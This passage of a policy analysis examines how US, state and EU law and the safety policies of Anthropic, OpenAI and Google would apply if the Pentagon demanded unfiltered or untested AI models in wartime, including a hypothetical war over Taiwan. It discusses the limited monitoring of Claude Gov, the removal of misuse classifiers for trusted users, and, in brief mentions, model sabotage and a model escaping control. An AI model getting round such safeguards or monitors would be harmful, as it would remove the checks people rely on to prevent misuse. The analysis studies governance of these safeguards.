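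Court documents support the general picture but don't confirm either operation. The D.C. Circuit wrote in its April order that the Pentagon began using Claude "in connection with various military operations" in 2024, as quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). In his memorandum, Michael complained that Anthropic's leadership had questioned the use of its technology during active operations. He said in a later declaration that an unnamed Anthropic executive had made a comment to a software vendor. Before the designations, Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to that use of its technology.

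Neither report describes Claude firing a weapon on its own or spying on Americans, so both operations may have stayed within Anthropic's limits. Anthropic could not have checked, because it cannot see the Pentagon's prompts.

If the report about Iran is right, the Pentagon kept relying on a supplier during a war after calling it an unacceptable threat. The six-month phase-out allowed this, and replacing a model already built into military systems takes time. This continued reliance suggests that a developer has some bargaining power at the start of a war, but less as its customer moves to other models. By November, Michael said the Pentagon was no longer using Claude for "war activities".

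### Whether the talks influenced version 3.0

Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitment to pause in version 3.0 of its safety policy, which took effect on 24 February, the day Hegseth issued his ultimatum. It is natural to suspect a link, because a company that might soon lose government work, or be forced to supply a model, had an obvious reason to want fewer commitments that could stop its AI development.

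Other evidence suggests that the Pentagon's pressure did not prompt the revision. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to remove limits on the military's use of Claude, and the new safety policy removed none of them. Two days after the policy took effect, Anthropic publicly refused the demand. Judge Lin's account of the negotiations does not mention the safety policy. Anthropic's stated concern about careless rivals had been in its policy since 2024. Anthropic had probably begun the complete rewrite before the ultimatum, though not necessarily before the talks began in autumn 2025.

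The Pentagon's pressure might have affected the timing or final wording, but a direct concession seems unlikely, since the Pentagon would have gained nothing it had asked for.

### Safeguards and tests on military models

Anthropic kept its two limits even though, as it told the California court, the designation and related bans could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. It could afford to refuse. Adevărul reports that it raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares in November. A smaller developer that depended on defence contracts would have found the threat much harder to resist.

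The litigation also showed that Anthropic has little control over a model once the Pentagon has it. The commercial version of Claude has real-time safeguards that can detect harmful activity and sometimes intervene. Claude Gov has only a limited monitor that gives prompts a risk score. The monitor cannot block anything, and Anthropic cannot see the scores.

This suggests that the classifiers Anthropic uses to block help with biological weapons do not run on Claude Gov, at least not in their usual form. Lin does not discuss the ASL-3 standard or name the Claude Gov models that the Pentagon used, so it is unclear whether Anthropic relied on its exemption for trusted users or on other protections. Either way, the Pentagon had a model with fewer active safeguards before it demanded that Anthropic permit all lawful uses.

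The Pentagon and outside cloud providers test each new Claude model before military use. They give it prompts that resemble real tasks and compare its answers with human responses and earlier baselines. Anthropic does not run or supervise these tests. The tests should show whether Claude can do a job, but Lin does not say whether they check for the dangers described in Anthropic's safety policy, such as sabotage by the model or help with a biological weapon.

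The Pentagon is not known to have asked Anthropic to skip its own tests for those dangers or to hand over a model before its safeguards were ready, so the dispute gives no direct evidence of how Anthropic would respond to such a request. The September ruling also would not clearly help the Pentagon enforce one. The judges were worried that Anthropic might change how a model behaves inside military systems, and an unfinished model that Anthropic withheld would not be in those systems.

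## What the law lets governments and developers do in a war

In a war, the US government could legally order an AI developer to put military work first, and probably to supply a model it already sells. The law is unsettled on whether the government could also make the developer remove its usual limits or retrain the model. Most laws on safety policies would let a developer weaken its policy if it disclosed the change.

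### How the Defense Production Act ranks orders

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, during the Korean War. Title I of the Act lets the president require companies to accept defence contracts and perform them ahead of other work. It also lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that the government often uses the power to put its contracts first, including for software. The government has barely used the allocation power since the Korean War.

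The Commerce Department runs the system under a regulation, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Defense Priorities and Allocations System*. An order works like this:

1. An authorised agency places a "rated" order for an approved defence programme. The order must give a delivery date, and "as soon as possible" does not count as one.
2. The agency rates the order DO or DX. DX orders come before DO orders, and both come before ordinary ones. A directive from Commerce can outrank them all.
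3. The company has 15 working days to accept or reject a DO order and 10 for a DX order. It cannot refuse because it has promised its capacity to ordinary customers. If it cannot meet the date, it must offer the earliest date it can.
4. The company places rated orders with its own suppliers for whatever it needs. An AI developer would pass the rating to its cloud provider, which would then have to put the military work ahead of other customers' work.

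The regulation covers technical information, processes and services as well as goods, so it could cover access to a model and perhaps the model's weights.

Allocation goes further, letting Commerce make a company reserve capacity for orders it has not yet received, cap the amount of a service available for a particular use, or tell the company to do or stop doing something. For example, Commerce might reserve half of a developer's computing power for the Pentagon, which would leave less for paying customers and for safety testing.

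According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), the president must also find the material scarce, critical and essential to national defence. The statute requires this finding for controlling the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, so the requirement may not apply to a single order for a model. If it did apply, the government would probably have to argue that computing power is scarce, since a model is easy to copy.

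### Protection for companies that comply

A company that obeys an order under the Act is not liable for damages or penalties that result "directly or indirectly" from doing so, even if a court later finds the order invalid (U.S. Code, title 50, section 4557). Refusing an order can be a crime, punishable by up to a $10,000 fine and a year in prison. A developer that doubted an order's legality would therefore be much safer obeying it.

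The protection covers only compliance with an order. A developer that voluntarily removed a filter to help the Pentagon could not claim it, so a developer willing to help might prefer to receive an order.

California can fine a developer for breaking its published safety framework, but a developer acting under a federal order would have a strong argument that the Act's protection from "penalties" also covers state fines.

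### Authority until 11 December 2026

Most of the Act's powers expire unless Congress renews them. Congress let them lapse in October and November 2025, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, then extended them twice, the second time until 30 September 2026. A temporary funding law later moved the date to 11 December, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Authorizing Extensions* (2026). The law took effect when the president signed it on 2 September, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*.

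Congress may well extend the Act again with another temporary funding law, one of the outcomes that Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms* (2026) expects for the December deadline. If the Act lapsed, the government would still have some power, because the regulation also bases priority ratings on the Selective Service Act, although it bases allocations on the Defense Production Act alone. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) notes that the protection for companies that comply does not expire.

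A House bill, H.R. 7688, would renew the Act until 2031 and limit Title I to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public-health emergencies. A House committee approved it 41 to 0 in April. The limit would make little difference in a war, because the president could declare a national emergency, though it could have mattered in a peacetime dispute such as the one between the Pentagon and Anthropic.

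The Act also provides for voluntary agreements among companies, under a provision that does not expire. The president used it in June 2026 to address bottlenecks in munitions production during the war with Iran, according to CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing*. If the president approved, the same provision might let AI developers agree on common safeguards with some protection from antitrust law. American developers would then have less reason to fear one another's carelessness, though Chinese laboratories would remain outside the agreement.

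### Whether the Act could remove a model's limits

In February the administration threatened to use the Act against Anthropic, but it apparently dropped the threat within days, so no court ruled on it. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, distinguishes two demands the government might have made, one for Claude without its contractual limits and one for a retrained Claude.

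An order for an existing model on its usual terms would be easier to defend than either. An unreleased model is a harder case, because the regulation lets a company refuse an order for something it makes only for its own use if it has filled no orders for it in the past two years. A model that OpenAI uses only internally seems to qualify. The government could reply that OpenAI sells access to similar models every day, and Commerce can also override this ground for refusal.

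If the government wanted a model without its contractual limits, it could argue that it was asking for the same product, with the same weights and abilities, on different terms. The Act lets the president allocate services "upon such conditions" as he considers necessary. Anthropic could answer that its restrictions are part of the service and that it offers Claude to no one without them. The regulation also lets a supplier refuse a customer who will not meet its "regularly established terms of sale", again unless Commerce directs otherwise.

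Rozenshtein thinks the breadth of the allocation power arguably favours the government. He quotes Charlie Bullock, who has studied how the Act applies to AI, as saying that neither side's argument is "a slam dunk". Anthropic had already offered the Pentagon looser terms than other customers get, which makes it harder for the company to argue that any particular restriction is part of the product.

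Misuse filters fall somewhere between contract terms and training. A developer can switch off a separate classifier without changing the model. If the developer already exempts trusted users from that classifier, the government could argue that the unfiltered version is an existing product. A developer that exempted nobody would have a better case for refusing to supply it.

Retraining looks much more like making a new product. James Baker, a former military appeals judge whom Rozenshtein cites, notes that some agencies think the Act can make companies accept orders for things they don't normally make. Baker argues that Congress would have needed to grant that power clearly, and it did not. The Supreme Court's major questions doctrine, under which judges doubt claims of vast power based on ambiguous laws, supports his argument. In the government's favor, the Act's definition of "services"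 includes the development of a critical technology item, which might cover retraining.

The closest precedent is the FBI's attempt in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. A magistrate judge in New York refused one such request, finding that Congress had chosen not to give the government that power. But the FBI relied on the All Writs Act, a law that fills gaps in court procedure. The government would start with a stronger case under the Defense Production Act, which expressly allows compulsion.

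Lee, Loring and Ryan (2026), of the law firm Jones Walker, describe the threat to Anthropic as an attempt to make a company redesign its product's safety architecture. An order to retrain Claude would fit that description, but the Pentagon's known demand was about contract terms.

| Demand | Government's best argument | Developer's best argument | Stronger side |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model already on sale, on its usual terms | The Act clearly covers priority access | The order does not meet the regulation's requirements | Government |
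| The same model without contractual limits | The product is unchanged, and the president may set conditions | The limits are part of the service | Government, slightly |
| The same model without its filters | Trusted users already have exemptions | Nobody has been offered an unfiltered version | Depends on the developer's past exemptions |
| A retrained model | "Services" include developing critical technology | The Act does not clearly cover new products | Developer |

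### Free speech

Forcing Anthropic to retrain Claude to help with mass surveillance would also raise a free-speech objection. If training choices are editorial choices, this would make the company express values it rejects. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court accepted that some decisions by social media companies about what to show users are protected expression, but several justices doubted how far that protection extends to decisions made by algorithms.

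The government could argue that a model on a classified network is a tool for its own staff, and that nobody would take its answers for Anthropic's opinions. That reply seems strong when the model controls equipment or sorts data, but weaker when it writes advice. The free-speech argument would be weak against an order for an unmodified model, because the company would not have to change anything the model expresses. The California ruling for Anthropic does not settle the free-speech question, because it concerned punishment for the company's public statements.

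Rozenshtein expects a developer to obey under protest and immediately ask a court to suspend the order. A court can act within days, but by then the military might already have a copy of the model. The threat of an order might also be enough. Baker observes that the government can get what it wants through consultation merely because it may have a power it could use.

### What counts as a lawful use

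Under an "all lawful uses" contract, the military may do more with a model whenever the government relaxes a rule, without asking the developer to change anything.

The main rule on autonomous weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, revised in January 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. The directive does not ban these weapons, but it requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This standard does not require a person to approve each strike.

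Three senior officials must review most such weapons before formal development, and three must review them again before the military uses them. They consider, among other things, whether testing shows that the weapon works as intended and whether it can stay within set limits of time and area. Some weapons are exempt, such as supervised systems that defend a ship against incoming missiles. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the senior review, though not the separate legal review, for urgent military need, which a war would readily create.

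The directive is department policy, so the secretary can rewrite it. Congress has required the Pentagon to report changes within 30 days, but that requirement doesn't give lawmakers a veto. The laws of war would still apply, including the ban on deliberately attacking civilians. They restrict what a weapon may do, but they don't contain a general ban on letting software choose the target.

President Biden's national-security memorandum on AI, issued on 24 October 2024, came with a list of prohibited uses. Agencies could not use AI to suppress free speech unlawfully, to estimate civilian casualties before a strike without rigorous testing and human oversight, or to remove people from decisions on using nuclear weapons. Some bans added little because they covered only conduct that was already unlawful, but the one on nuclear weapons was more specific.

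The memorandum's current force is unclear. In January 2025 President Trump revoked the 2023 executive order that had called for it, and told officials to review policies made under that order. The revocation alone did not cancel the memorandum. Even if the prohibitions still apply, a president could remove them without Congress's approval. A developer that wanted to keep one of these limits through a war would need it in its own contract, and the Pentagon has been unwilling to accept such terms.

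### California's SB 53

California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers that train the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million to follow their published safety frameworks. Each framework must describe the developer's thresholds, its safeguards and how it protects its model weights, but the law does not prescribe the thresholds or safeguards.

A developer that ignores its own framework breaks the law, but it may weaken the framework if it discloses the change within 30 days. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, which is very little for a company with billions in revenue. The law also forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk or compliance, so a company would risk breaking the law if it kept advertising a safeguard it had dropped.

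SB 53 rules out one form of the marginal-risk argument. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes danger from information that is already public in a similar form, but only if the source is something other than a foundation model. A developer therefore cannot claim this exclusion on the grounds that a Chinese model gives out the same information. The developer could still write a competitor clause into its framework, since the law lets it choose its own safeguards.

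Several exceptions would matter more in a war. The definition of catastrophic risk also excludes "lawful activity of the federal government". The law does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal agency's contract with a developer, so a secrecy term in a Pentagon contract might override a duty to publish. Developers may also redact what they publish to protect national security, but they must describe and justify any redaction as far as that concern allows, and keep the unredacted text for five years. California could end up with a record of the change that the public could not read until much later, if ever.

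### New York, Illinois and federal efforts to override them

Under New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, a developer could still change its safety framework in a war but would have to disclose the change. The bill that legislators first passed in 2025 would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which might have stopped a developer from weakening its safeguards. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that brought the law much closer to California's. The law now requires developers to publish their frameworks and report safety incidents within 72 hours.

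Illinois' SB 315 is another state measure aimed at developers of the most capable models. Its effect in a war would depend on whether it sets any safeguards itself or, like SB 53, leaves them to the developer. A valid order under the Defense Production Act would probably override even a strict state rule, because federal law prevails over conflicting state law.

The federal government has also tried to override state AI laws more broadly. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on such laws from a budget bill. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, and Congress does not appear to have passed a general override. If Congress passed one without adding federal duties, American developers could again abandon their published frameworks without breaking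 any law written specifically for AI developers.

### The EU's AI Act and Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act does not apply to AI systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes, whoever operates them. If a developer sells the same system to an army and to ordinary businesses, the Act still covers its civilian use. A model built only for the Pentagon would normally be outside the Act anyway, because the developer would not be placing it on the European market.

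In addition to disclosure, the Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models on that market to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, test their models, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also require a developer to restrict a model or withdraw it from the market.

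Developers can use a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, and xAI signed only its safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, but the Act still applies to it.

Under the Code, a developer may update its safety framework, but it must explain how and why in a changelog and give the Commission's AI Office access to the updated version, generally within five business days. It must also keep the framework up to date with the state of the art, and a change made only to keep pace with a careless rival would be hard to justify on those grounds. The developer sets its own standard for acceptable risk, but it commits to going ahead only if the risk meets that standard, and the AI Office can question the standard.

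The Code also uses other models for comparison, in almost the opposite way to a competitor clause. A developer can do less testing if its model is at least as safe as a "safe reference model". Except for some older models, the reference model must have gone through a full risk assessment with an acceptable result, and the developer must know enough about it to make the comparison. An unsafe Chinese model could not qualify, so a developer could not use this provision to do less testing just because its own model was slightly safer than that one.

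The EU rules are the most likely of these laws to stop a developer from weakening safeguards on a public model. But a developer could keep the safeguards in Europe and remove them elsewhere, or leave the European market. In a war, the Commission might also hesitate to fine an American company whose models European armies relied on.

| Instrument | Could it stop a developer from weakening its policy? | What the developer must disclose | Maximum penalty |
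|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | No, but the developer must follow whichever version is in force | Material changes and reasons within 30 days, with redactions | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | No | Its framework, and safety incidents within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| EU AI Act | Possibly, for models on the European market | Serious incidents, to the authorities | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
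| EU Code of Practice | Only through the developer's own commitments and the Act | Framework changes, to the AI Office | None of its own |

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. AP reported that the companies agreed to police themselves through internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. An auditor might notice that a company had weakened its safeguards, and that finding could embarrass the company or alert its board.

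The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, though Trump called it "morally binding". It does not limit the government's powers under the Defense Production Act or prevent a company from changing its safety policy. Trump said he would appoint someone to oversee the accord, but in a war that official would answer to the same president who was asking the companies for their models.

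## What the provisions would permit in a war over Taiwan

The following scenario is hypothetical. China blockades Taiwan, American ships try to break through, and the two navies start fighting. In the second week, US intelligence reports that a Chinese developer has given China's armed forces a model able to replace the developer's own research staff. The developer has not released the model, and the report describes its safeguards as minimal. The Pentagon then asks Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind for four things:

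1. military use of a model they already sell
2. a version of that model without misuse filters
3. their newest model within three weeks, before they have finished testing it for catastrophic risk
4. continued training of the next model without the security they recommend for it

Suppose also that the companies still have the policies they had at the start of December 2026, and that the Pentagon asks for their help rather than ordering it. If it compelled them under the Defense Production Act, their policies would matter much less.

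### Military use of a model already on sale

All three companies could agree to the first request without using any exception in their safety policies. To use Claude, the Pentagon would have to lift or waive its supply-chain-risk designation of Anthropic.

Anthropic would presumably insist again on its limits on mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The surveillance limit would hardly affect a naval war, but the weapons limit might. If China jammed radio links over the Taiwan Strait, an operator could not approve a drone's target. The commander would have to let software choose the target or do without the drone. Anthropic would not let Claude choose the target, though the Pentagon's directive could allow it.

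OpenAI's principles are looser about weapons because they don't require a person to approve each strike. An order to attack landing ships in a marked stretch of sea for six hours might satisfy them. Google removed the specific exclusion for weapons from its principles in February 2025.

Google would probably not have to test the model again either. Version 3.1 of its safety policy, the *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), requires an assessment of dangerous capabilities before a new frontier model's first external deployment. A later version of the model needs another assessment only if it is materially more capable and the change could undermine the earlier case that the risk was acceptable. Moving an existing model to a military network would not make it more capable.

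### A version without misuse filters

Anthropic could exempt the Pentagon from its misuse classifiers as a trusted user without amending its policy. On 30 November 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models because the classifiers were not yet good enough for them (Johnson 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). That pause might not stop Anthropic from supplying the same models to the Pentagon, because an exempt customer does not use the classifiers.

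OpenAI could also relax the filters for a small group of vetted users if it judged the remaining risk acceptable. It would need its competitor clause only for a wider change. In its summary of the clause, OpenAI mentions only a rival that "releases" a high-risk system, but the clause itself also covers unreleased systems like the Chinese model. But that model would hardly justify weaker filters for the public, because ordinary attackers cannot use it.

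Google builds the marginal-risk argument into its ordinary decisions about misuse. To decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable, it considers what other publicly available models can do and how well their developers protect them. Google reasons that if those models are similarly capable and have few protections, its own release probably adds little risk. It attaches none of OpenAI's four conditions to this reasoning, so it would not have to announce that a rival had affected its decision.

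The secret Chinese model would not count, because it is not publicly available. Google could instead cite the scope of the deployment, another factor on its list, and argue that a few vetted officers on a closed network pose little risk. If the Chinese developer later published the model's weights, Google could cite the release to argue for weaker filters for all users.

Google does not list other companies' models as a factor when it assesses protections for a model that could automate AI research. This is sensible, because a rival's unsafe model does not make Google's own model less likely to escape control.

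An earlier version of the framework warned that Google's adoption of its protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. The overview of the current version omits that warning, but it still says that some measures protect society effectively only if all relevant organisations provide similar protection.

### A new model before its tests are finished

Google's policy is the hardest to reconcile with early delivery. The Pentagon is an external customer, so Google would normally have to assess the new model's dangerous capabilities before delivering it. A footnote allows Google to skip this assessment for "low-risk external deployments", such as access for a small number of trusted testers, if the appropriate governance function accepts the remaining risk. A trial by twenty analysts at one headquarters might qualify, but it would be much harder to call use across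 the Pacific Fleet low-risk.

Google would still make the decision itself. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, calls the new section on governance thin and says the framework relies on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

If the tests were unfinished, OpenAI might not know whether the model had reached the High level and needed stronger safeguards before delivery. The competitor clause would not help much, because it lets OpenAI lower safeguards but does not mention skipping tests. The Safety Advisory Group could recommend more evaluation or stronger protections, but OpenAI's leadership could deliver the model anyway if it considered the existing safeguards sufficient.

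OpenAI promises to publish its safety findings with each frontier model release. A secret delivery to the Pentagon might not count as a release, so OpenAI might not have to report on that model. The competitor clause also depends on a release, so OpenAI might not be able to cite a secret Chinese model under it.

The text of Anthropic's policy poses the fewest obstacles. Its testing requirement does not clearly cover a model supplied only to the Pentagon. The Responsible Scaling Officer must approve relevant deployment decisions on the basis of the company's risk assessments, but Anthropic sets no minimum for how complete those assessments must be.

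Suppose Anthropic published a Risk Report on 1 February and delivered the new model on 22 March. The next report might not appear until 1 August, more than four months after the delivery, and it might not cover that model. Employees could report breaches of the policy through Anthropic's channel, anonymously if they wished. But an employee who thought the delivery was reckless would struggle to show that it broke a rule.

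Even completed tests might not settle the question. Anthropic decided in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the company's threshold for AI research, but said that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". With a three-week deadline, a developer would have to rely on judgement even more.

The duties to delay in Appendix A are the remaining obstacle, and they may already be relevant. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic told US securities regulators on 10 November 2026 that it had met its threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic based this on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, it had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though Anthropic was uncertain. Appendix A covers highly capable models that Anthropic has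 or will "imminently" develop, so it could apply to the next model.

In the scenario, neither duty would apply, because a careless rival already has such a model. The policy requires only that a competitor has developed such a model or is about to, so a secret military system would count. The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* describes the exception more narrowly, as allowing Anthropic to continue if a competitor has already released a comparable model.

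### Training without the recommended security

Anthropic could continue training without breaking a promise, because its policy only recommends protection against theft by top-tier states. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi called version 3.0 of the policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". Because the policy does not promise a pause, there would be no waiver for the Pentagon to request or for Anthropic to disclose in wartime.

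A war over Taiwan would make Anthropic's security recommendation stricter. Anthropic recommends security strong enough to stop the most capable plausible attackers who are not part of a credible safety regime. If China joined such a regime in peacetime, developers would no longer have to treat it as a threat to their model weights. In a war, Chinese intelligence would be the main threat. The gap between the security Anthropic recommends and the security it has promised would widen while the Pentagon was asking the company to hurry.

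OpenAI could continue training a model it expected to reach its High capability level, but it would have to halt work on one it expected to reach Critical unless it used the competitor clause. OpenAI should find using the clause hard to justify, because weaker security would make it easier for China to steal a model better than any of China's own.

Google allows further development if its security reaches the recommended level or if it otherwise considers its security adequate. One example it gives of adequate security is protection that matches or exceeds that of other models with similar capabilities or risk profiles. Google does not require these models to be publicly available, so the secret Chinese model could count as a comparison for security, although it could not for filters. If the Chinese developer guarded its weights badly, Google could claim to meet this standard with equally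 weak security.

That would be a poor test in this scenario. China does not need to steal its own model, so the protection around that model is very weak evidence of how well Google must guard a better one from Chinese spies. Google would still have to conclude that its own security was adequate, and it could decide that matching the Chinese developer's security was not enough.

### The four requests compared

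The table applies if companies are free to refuse the Pentagon's request and none amends its policy first. The disclosure column covers only what the provisions discussed here require, not any legal duties.

| Request | Developer | What the texts permit | Who decides | What it must disclose | What remains forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing model | Anthropic | Yes, with two limits | Management; the Responsible Scaling Officer reviews major contracts | No duty to name the customer | Mass surveillance of Americans; fully autonomous weapons |
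| | OpenAI | Yes, after its own review | Management | No duty to announce the work | Mass domestic surveillance; force without appropriate human judgement |
| | Google | Yes | Management | No duty to announce the work | No specific military use |
| No misuse filters for military users | Anthropic | Yes, as an exemption for trusted users | Not specified; the Responsible Scaling Officer reviews major contracts | Noteworthy changes, generally in a later Risk Report | Weaker ASL-3 protections for the public |
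| | OpenAI | Yes, if the remaining risk is acceptable | Chief executive or designee; the board may reverse the decision | An acknowledgement, if it uses the competitor clause | Safeguards no stronger than the rival's, if it uses the clause |
| | Google | Yes, if the remaining risk is acceptable | Google's internal governance | No duty to say that a rival affected the decision | A deployment whose risk Google considers unacceptable |
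| Untested model | Anthropic | Probably | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Possibly nothing | Nothing specific, unless a duty to delay applies |
| | OpenAI | Only if it considers the safeguards sufficient | Chief executive or designee; the board may reverse the decision | Safety findings, if the delivery counts as a release | Deploying a High or Critical model without sufficient safeguards |
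| | Google | Only as a low-risk deployment | The "appropriate governance function" | No duty to announce the exception | Wide use before the capability assessment |
| Training without recommended security | Anthropic | Yes | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; also the board and Trust if a Risk Report relies heavily on marginal risk | The overall risk, in a Risk Report that covers the model | Dropping its ASL-3 protections |
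| | OpenAI | Yes for a High model; for a Critical one, only under the competitor clause | Chief executive or designee; the board may reverse the decision | An acknowledgement, if it uses the clause | Developing a Critical model without sufficient safeguards, unless the clause applies |
| | Google | Yes, if it considers lesser security adequate | Google's internal governance | No duty to name the model it used for comparison | Security that Google considers inadequate |

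### Delays that no policy required

Companies can be more careful than their policies require. Anthropic has pushed back the first stage of training its next model from November 2026 to January 2027, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report. Amodei said that no specific incident had prompted the delay and that he would extend it if progress on safety was unsatisfactory. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company is using the time to move technical staff to safety and security work and set up computing systems that better protect its model weights.

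This is almost the opposite of the fourth request, and Anthropic's policy does not appear to have required it. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement, so it did not obviously upset investors, though share prices rise for many reasons.

A war would put much more pressure on such a delay. Amodei called six weeks "substantial" because American developers are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. A six-week delay would use up 12 to 23 per cent of that lead. In the scenario, the lead is already gone, and Amodei wrote in the same essay that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He also wrote, as Johnson reports, that Anthropic's strategy does not mean rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. The Pentagon could quote the first statement to justify early delivery, and an employee could quote the second to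 oppose it.

Anthropic also plans a 14-day wait before it uses newly trained models to research future ones. That would not delay a delivery to the Pentagon, because the wait applies to Anthropic's own research. The outside evaluators embedded at Anthropic might notice that it had cut its tests short, but Johnson does not report that they can stop a delivery.

An exercise would better test how the companies would respond. Anthropic's second policy committed it to rehearsing for a pause, but version 3.4 contains no such commitment. A realistic exercise would give company leaders and Pentagon officials an intelligence report that the companies could not check, and three weeks to decide.

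### Evidence that only the government has

In the scenario, the Pentagon wants the models, and the US government also supplies the evidence that would justify relaxing the safeguards. The officials might be entirely honest, but they would have an interest in the companies finding that evidence convincing.

OpenAI might have to rely on a classified briefing to a few executives with security clearance to "rigorously confirm" what the Chinese developer had done. Safety Advisory Group members without clearance would have to recommend safeguards without knowing why the company wanted to lower them. If Anthropic relied heavily on marginal risk, a trustee without clearance might have to vote on a Risk Report whose central claim they could not read.

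Even reviewers with good access may be unable to tell whether a model has crossed a threshold. In 2026, Anthropic let METR examine internal data and interview its staff. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but said those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. An intelligence agency watching a hostile laboratory would usually have much less information.

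The public would have even less information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic made the redactions to avoid helping other developers move faster. This was in peacetime, and METR could publish its overall conclusions and say that redactions had affected what it could show. A company citing classified intelligence might not be able to disclose even that much.

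An independent body with security clearance could check the intelligence before a company relied on it. Amodei has suggested that new legislation could let a federal AI centre decide when developers should pause. Such a centre could have access to the intelligence and the companies' test results. But if it reported to the president, as the Pentagon does, it might not be independent enough to contradict the Pentagon during a war.

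### If the United States has a clear lead

Now suppose the intelligence report puts the Chinese developer a year behind. This should strengthen the case for finishing the tests, but it would not necessarily oblige Anthropic to delay, because that duty depends on Anthropic's own lead over every competitor, including OpenAI and Google. Amodei says American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If all three were a few months from a highly capable model, none would have a clear lead over the others, even though the United States would have a clear lead over China.

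Anthropic might then have to match its American rivals' safety measures, but this requirement would not apply if even one rival could not show that it had contained the risk. So although a national lead creates time for safety work, Anthropic's policy does not require the company to use that time.

If Anthropic alone were ahead, it would have to refuse to deliver a highly capable model early unless it had a strong argument that it had contained catastrophic risk. That duty lasts only while Anthropic believes its lead is significant, so officials who wanted the model could argue that a one-year lead was not significant in a war, or that Chinese spies would soon close the gap.

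OpenAI might be able to use its competitor clause even if American models were clearly ahead, because the clause depends on whether the rival's model has reached the High or Critical level, however far it trails OpenAI's. OpenAI first treated one of its own models as High for hacking in February 2026, so a Chinese model a year behind could plausibly reach that level in early 2027. But if OpenAI lowered the safeguards on a much stronger model, attackers would get help that the Chinese model could not provide. The clause's condition on overall risk should therefore prevent OpenAI from relaxing its safeguards in most cases.

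Google's text covers this variation better. For misuse filters, Google compares its model only with similarly capable ones, so a weaker Chinese model would not support the argument that Google's release adds little risk. For security, Google could still try to argue that a less capable model had a similar "risk profile".

### If the Chinese model proves weaker than reported

Suppose instead that the companies agree to all four requests, and six weeks later the intelligence agencies correct their report, concluding that the Chinese model writes code well but cannot replace researchers.

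The competitor clause does not require OpenAI to restore its safeguards, but OpenAI has separately committed to reassess them if new evidence emerges, and the correction would clearly qualify. The company might have to keep the correction secret even after publicly acknowledging the original adjustment. Other developers that had weakened their own safeguards in response to that adjustment would then not know that the reason for doing so had disappeared.

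Anthropic's policy is more lenient about temporary changes to safeguards than lasting ones, and the company could call an unfiltered military version temporary for as long as the war lasted. Google could no longer judge its security adequate by comparison with the Chinese model, and would need another reason to do so. It says it manages risk after deployment "as appropriate", so it could decide when to conduct any new review.

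By then, some of the effects would be permanent. The Pentagon would have the untested model on its own network, where Anthropic, at least, cannot alter or shut down a model. If Chinese spies had copied the next model's weights during those six weeks, better security afterwards would not recover them.
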